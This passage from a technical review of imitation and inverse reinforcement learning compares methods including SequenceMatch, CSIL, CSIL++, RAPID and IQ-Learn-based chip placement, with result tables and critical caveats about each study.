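The low figure for GSM8k may reflect the fact that only the final answer counts there, while the reward covers every token.

The correlations are encouraging, but they may say little about how well the reward ranks different answers to one prompt. If we ignore discounting, the value terms cancel along a text, and the total implied reward is

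V(prompt) + log-probability of the text

The first part is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Because the test pooled different prompts, a model could score well partly by separating easy prompts from hard ones. Likelihood training leaves the level of V arbitrary, which could explain why its correlations are near zero even if its log-probabilities are informative. Comparing several answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

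Wulfmeier and colleagues analysed these rewards but didn't train a new policy on them. The improvements in text quality came from the policy learned alongside the reward.

### Letting the model delete its mistakes

A robot that drifts off its path can often steer back, but a language model normally can't take back a token. Wulfmeier and colleagues think this is why online data helped so little. In a toy environment, online IQ-Learn's success rate was more than 11% higher than the offline version's when the agent could undo a wrong move, but the gap was much smaller when it couldn't.

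*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already let a language model undo mistakes by adding a backspace action that deletes the last token. The method trains the model's logits with IQ-Learn's objective and, like LS-IQ, penalises rewards on both the expert's and the learner's data. The learner's data consists of texts that the model generated earlier in training, so the method doesn't need to generate new ones for every update.

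Ordinary text contains no deletions, so the researchers inserted random wrong tokens, each followed by a backspace, into the demonstrations. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by training a small set of added weights.

On arithmetic problems, SequenceMatch was more accurate than both likelihood training and a version of behavioral cloning with the same inserted mistakes. Without inserted mistakes, the gain was small because the model had no examples of backspace to learn from. When given four partial solutions with wrong digits, the model deleted the wrong digits each time but didn't always reach the right answer.

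On web text, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 and likelihood training 0.85 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. Likelihood training with an added backspace action scored 0.84, so backspace alone doesn't explain the gain. Unlikelihood training, a simpler method that discourages repetition, scored 0.89, which is within the margin of error of SequenceMatch's score. SequenceMatch was slightly worse at predicting the next token of real text, as expected of a model that no longer optimises only for that.

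Cundy and Ermon used only the policy. The reward existed implicitly during training, but they neither evaluated it nor reused it.

### Using the reward hidden in a fine-tuned model

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) starts from the fact that, without a reward penalty, IQ-Learn has the same objective as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This also follows from the likelihood identity. Any fine-tuned model therefore already contains an implicit reward for every token. The paper uses this reward to improve the model further, so here the reward does affect the final policy.

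Retraining a model on its own reward with the same entropy weight would give back the same policy, because that policy is already optimal for that reward. The model can improve only if something changes, such as the entropy weight or the states in which it trains.

Other work on language models still learns a separate reward adversarially. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the likelihood of the demonstrations, as ML-IRL does, and turns it into a max-min problem between a reward model and the policy. IQ-Learn's success on text hasn't made this approach obsolete, and developers can store the explicit reward and use it separately.

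### Coherent soft imitation learning

Orsini and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to ruin a policy that starts out as a good behavioral clone of the expert. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) reports the same problem with IQ-Learn, whose initial reward is random. Their method, CSIL, avoids this by using a reward for which the cloned policy is already optimal.

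CSIL assumes that the expert balances reward against staying close to a prior policy p(a|s), usually one that chooses all actions equally often. With a weight of α on staying close, the expert's policy is

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The steps that led to the likelihood identity then give

α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

The right side is the true reward plus a shaping term with Φ = V. CSIL therefore clones the expert and uses the left side as its reward. If the clone matches the expert exactly and the expert follows the model, this reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward.

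With a uniform prior and α = 1, this reward is the log-probability reward from the discussion of ambiguity plus a constant, and it has the same weakness if the environment changes. Watson and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise because they want to improve the clone, not find out what the expert values.

The full method has four steps:

1. Clone the expert.
2. Compute the reward from the clone and the prior, and keep it fixed.
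3. Train a critic on the demonstrations with this reward.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with a weight β on staying close to a reference policy that is smaller than α.

The smaller weight allows the policy to change. If an expert chooses one of two actions with probability 0.73, halving the weight while keeping the uniform prior raises that probability to 0.88. In practice, Watson and colleagues found that training diverged with a uniform reference policy, so they kept the policy close to the clone instead.

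For the agent to return from unfamiliar states, the reward there must be near zero, so that the positive rewards for demonstrated actions make returning worthwhile. This requires the cloned policy to revert to the prior away from the data, but ordinary networks tend to choose extreme actions there with high confidence. Watson and colleagues therefore gave the policy network a wide final layer with periodic activations, which approximately produces the required behaviour. They also sometimes refine the reward during training with a minimax step to correct remaining errors, so some versions of CSIL still use an adversary.

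### How well CSIL works

Watson and colleagues trained each method in a small environment with one goal and one forbidden state, then tested its policy with a wind-like disturbance that was absent during training. CSIL scored 0.044 and GAIL 0.043, close to the expert's 0.052, while IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning each scored 0.002. On simulated walking robots, CSIL roughly matched the best of the other methods, which included SQIL and IQ-Learn. On tasks with a complex robot hand, CSIL matched or beat behavioural cloning, while the other methods struggled.

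These results are less certain than they look, because the reported scores come from the best point in training and CSIL did worse than GAIL in the 2025 PIRO benchmark.

CSIL also depends on the clone in a way that is hard to predict. It solved some control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone was ineffective. But it failed on an image-based assembly task where even a clone trained on many demonstrations failed.

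### Improving a large behaviour model

A large behaviour model is a robot policy with billions of parameters, trained by cloning on many demonstrations. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) refined one such model, pi-0.5, with CSIL++, an improved version of CSIL.

Running reinforcement learning on the whole model would take too much compute, so the model was frozen and a much smaller policy was trained alongside it. The robot's action is the average of the two policies' outputs. The small policy starts as a clone of the demonstrations, and this clone also supplies the reward. A more common design, in which the small policy outputs corrections to the large one, worked less well here, apparently because a clone of the corrections reflects the large model's errors more than the expert's behaviour and so gives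 a poorer reward.

The table shows median success rates on six simulated tasks. pi-0.5 had 200 demonstrations per task, and the second column shows the effect of using 2,000 instead. ResFit, an existing method, learns corrections from a sparse reward, which only indicates whether the task is complete. "Sparse reward" is the CSIL++ set-up with that signal in place of the learned reward.

| Task | pi-0.5 | 2,000 demonstrations | Sparse reward | ResFit | CSIL++ |
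|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | – | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Coffee | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mug Cleanup | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Threading | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Nut Assembly | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

CSIL++ matched or improved on pi-0.5 in every task and avoided the early drop common in this kind of training. According to the paper's abstract, CSIL++ reached at least 90% on five tasks, but the results show four. Its largest gain was on Threading, which requires precise insertion. It made little progress on Nut Assembly, where the additional demonstrations helped much more.

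The comparison with the sparse reward is the best evidence that the learned reward helps, because both versions had the same network and pretraining. But CSIL++ also keeps its policy close to the cloned one, and the sparse-reward version doesn't, so the learned reward may not account for all of the difference.

Scherer and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to push a cube along a track with a rounded tool that the cube easily slips off. CSIL++ reached near-perfect success after about 28 minutes of practice. The same amount of additional demonstration data raised pi-0.5's success rate to only about 50%.

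In these experiments, the robot learns only from the fixed reward after cloning, but that reward is not sufficient on its own. In simulation, the training code uses a success signal to end episodes, and the researchers shift the reward so that it is always negative, which gives the robot a reason to finish. The reward also reinforces any hesitation or bad habits in the demonstrations, because it measures only how typical an action is of the expert.

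### Flying a drone with LS-IQ

*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applied LS-IQ to fast drone flight among obstacles. The policy takes a depth image, the drone's motion and the direction of the goal, and outputs ten waypoints for the next second. The expert was a planning program that, unlike the learner, had a complete map of each simulated environment.

Plain LS-IQ, which continues its labels of 2 and −2 after an episode ends, was unstable here. According to Kim, Bae and colleagues, the agent received high rewards for reaching the end of an episode even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. They lowered the label of 2 to 0 and calculated the value of an ending directly instead of learning it.

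In the densest simulated forest, the drone flew an average of 40 metres with RAPID, 25 with AGILE, 22 with behavioural cloning and 19 with plain LS-IQ. AGILE requires new labels from the expert during training. In the sparsest forest, the drone flew about equally far with AGILE and RAPID. Because RAPID changed two things about the end of an episode, the test doesn't show which mattered more.

The policy also worked on a real drone without further training, at up to 8.8 metres per second. The drone slowed near obstacles, although the expert had flown at a constant speed. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy learned the intention to avoid collisions. But they had adjusted by hand how crashes count, so the behaviour may not come from the demonstrations alone. Only the policy flies the drone, and nobody tested the implied reward separately. The policy has no memory of earlier images,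 so the drone can get stuck in front of large walls.

### Placing components on a chip

The chip design study makes the most demanding use of the recovered reward. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) aimed to position large components, such as memory blocks, as well as human experts do. Earlier programs mostly minimised wire length, which misses much of what experts consider.

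The researchers had only the finished layouts, so they turned each one into a demonstration by assuming that the expert had placed the components one at a time in a set order. They trained IQ-Learn on 50 layouts of a single chip, extracted the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'), and used it to train new policies for that chip and for chips that were not in the training data. They did the same with a reward learned from preferences, for which they trained a model to prefer the expert's position for a component over a random one.

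The table shows how often each reward ranked the expert's choice above a random sample of alternatives.

| Chip | Used to train the reward? | Random model | Wire length | IQ-Learn | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| superblue1 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ariane136 | No, but similar | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| superblue18 | No, and different | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

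The preference reward was almost perfect on familiar designs but no better than the random model on a very different design. IQ-Learn's reward also lost accuracy on that design, but much less.

On seven unseen chips, policies trained on IQ-Learn's reward produced wiring about 9% shorter than that of MaskPlace, a program with the same policy network but a reward based on wire length. Their layouts also had less wiring congestion on all seven chips, but MaskPlace did better on the worst timing delay for three of them. On ariane133, one of the chips used for training, the wires were 24% longer than MaskPlace's, though the timing was better. Chen and colleagues report no failure in IQ-Learn's training.

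This does reuse a reward, but it doesn't test changed dynamics, because the rules for placing a component stay the same and only the components and their connections differ. The value terms also cancel here, as they do for text, so the total reward for a layout is a constant for that chip plus the discounted log-probabilities of its placements under the Q-network's policy. The new policy is therefore trained to find layouts that are already likely under the Q-network's estimate of expert behavior. The study doesn't compare this with running the Q-network's policy directly on the unseen chips, so it doesn't show how much the separate reward and the second round of training add.
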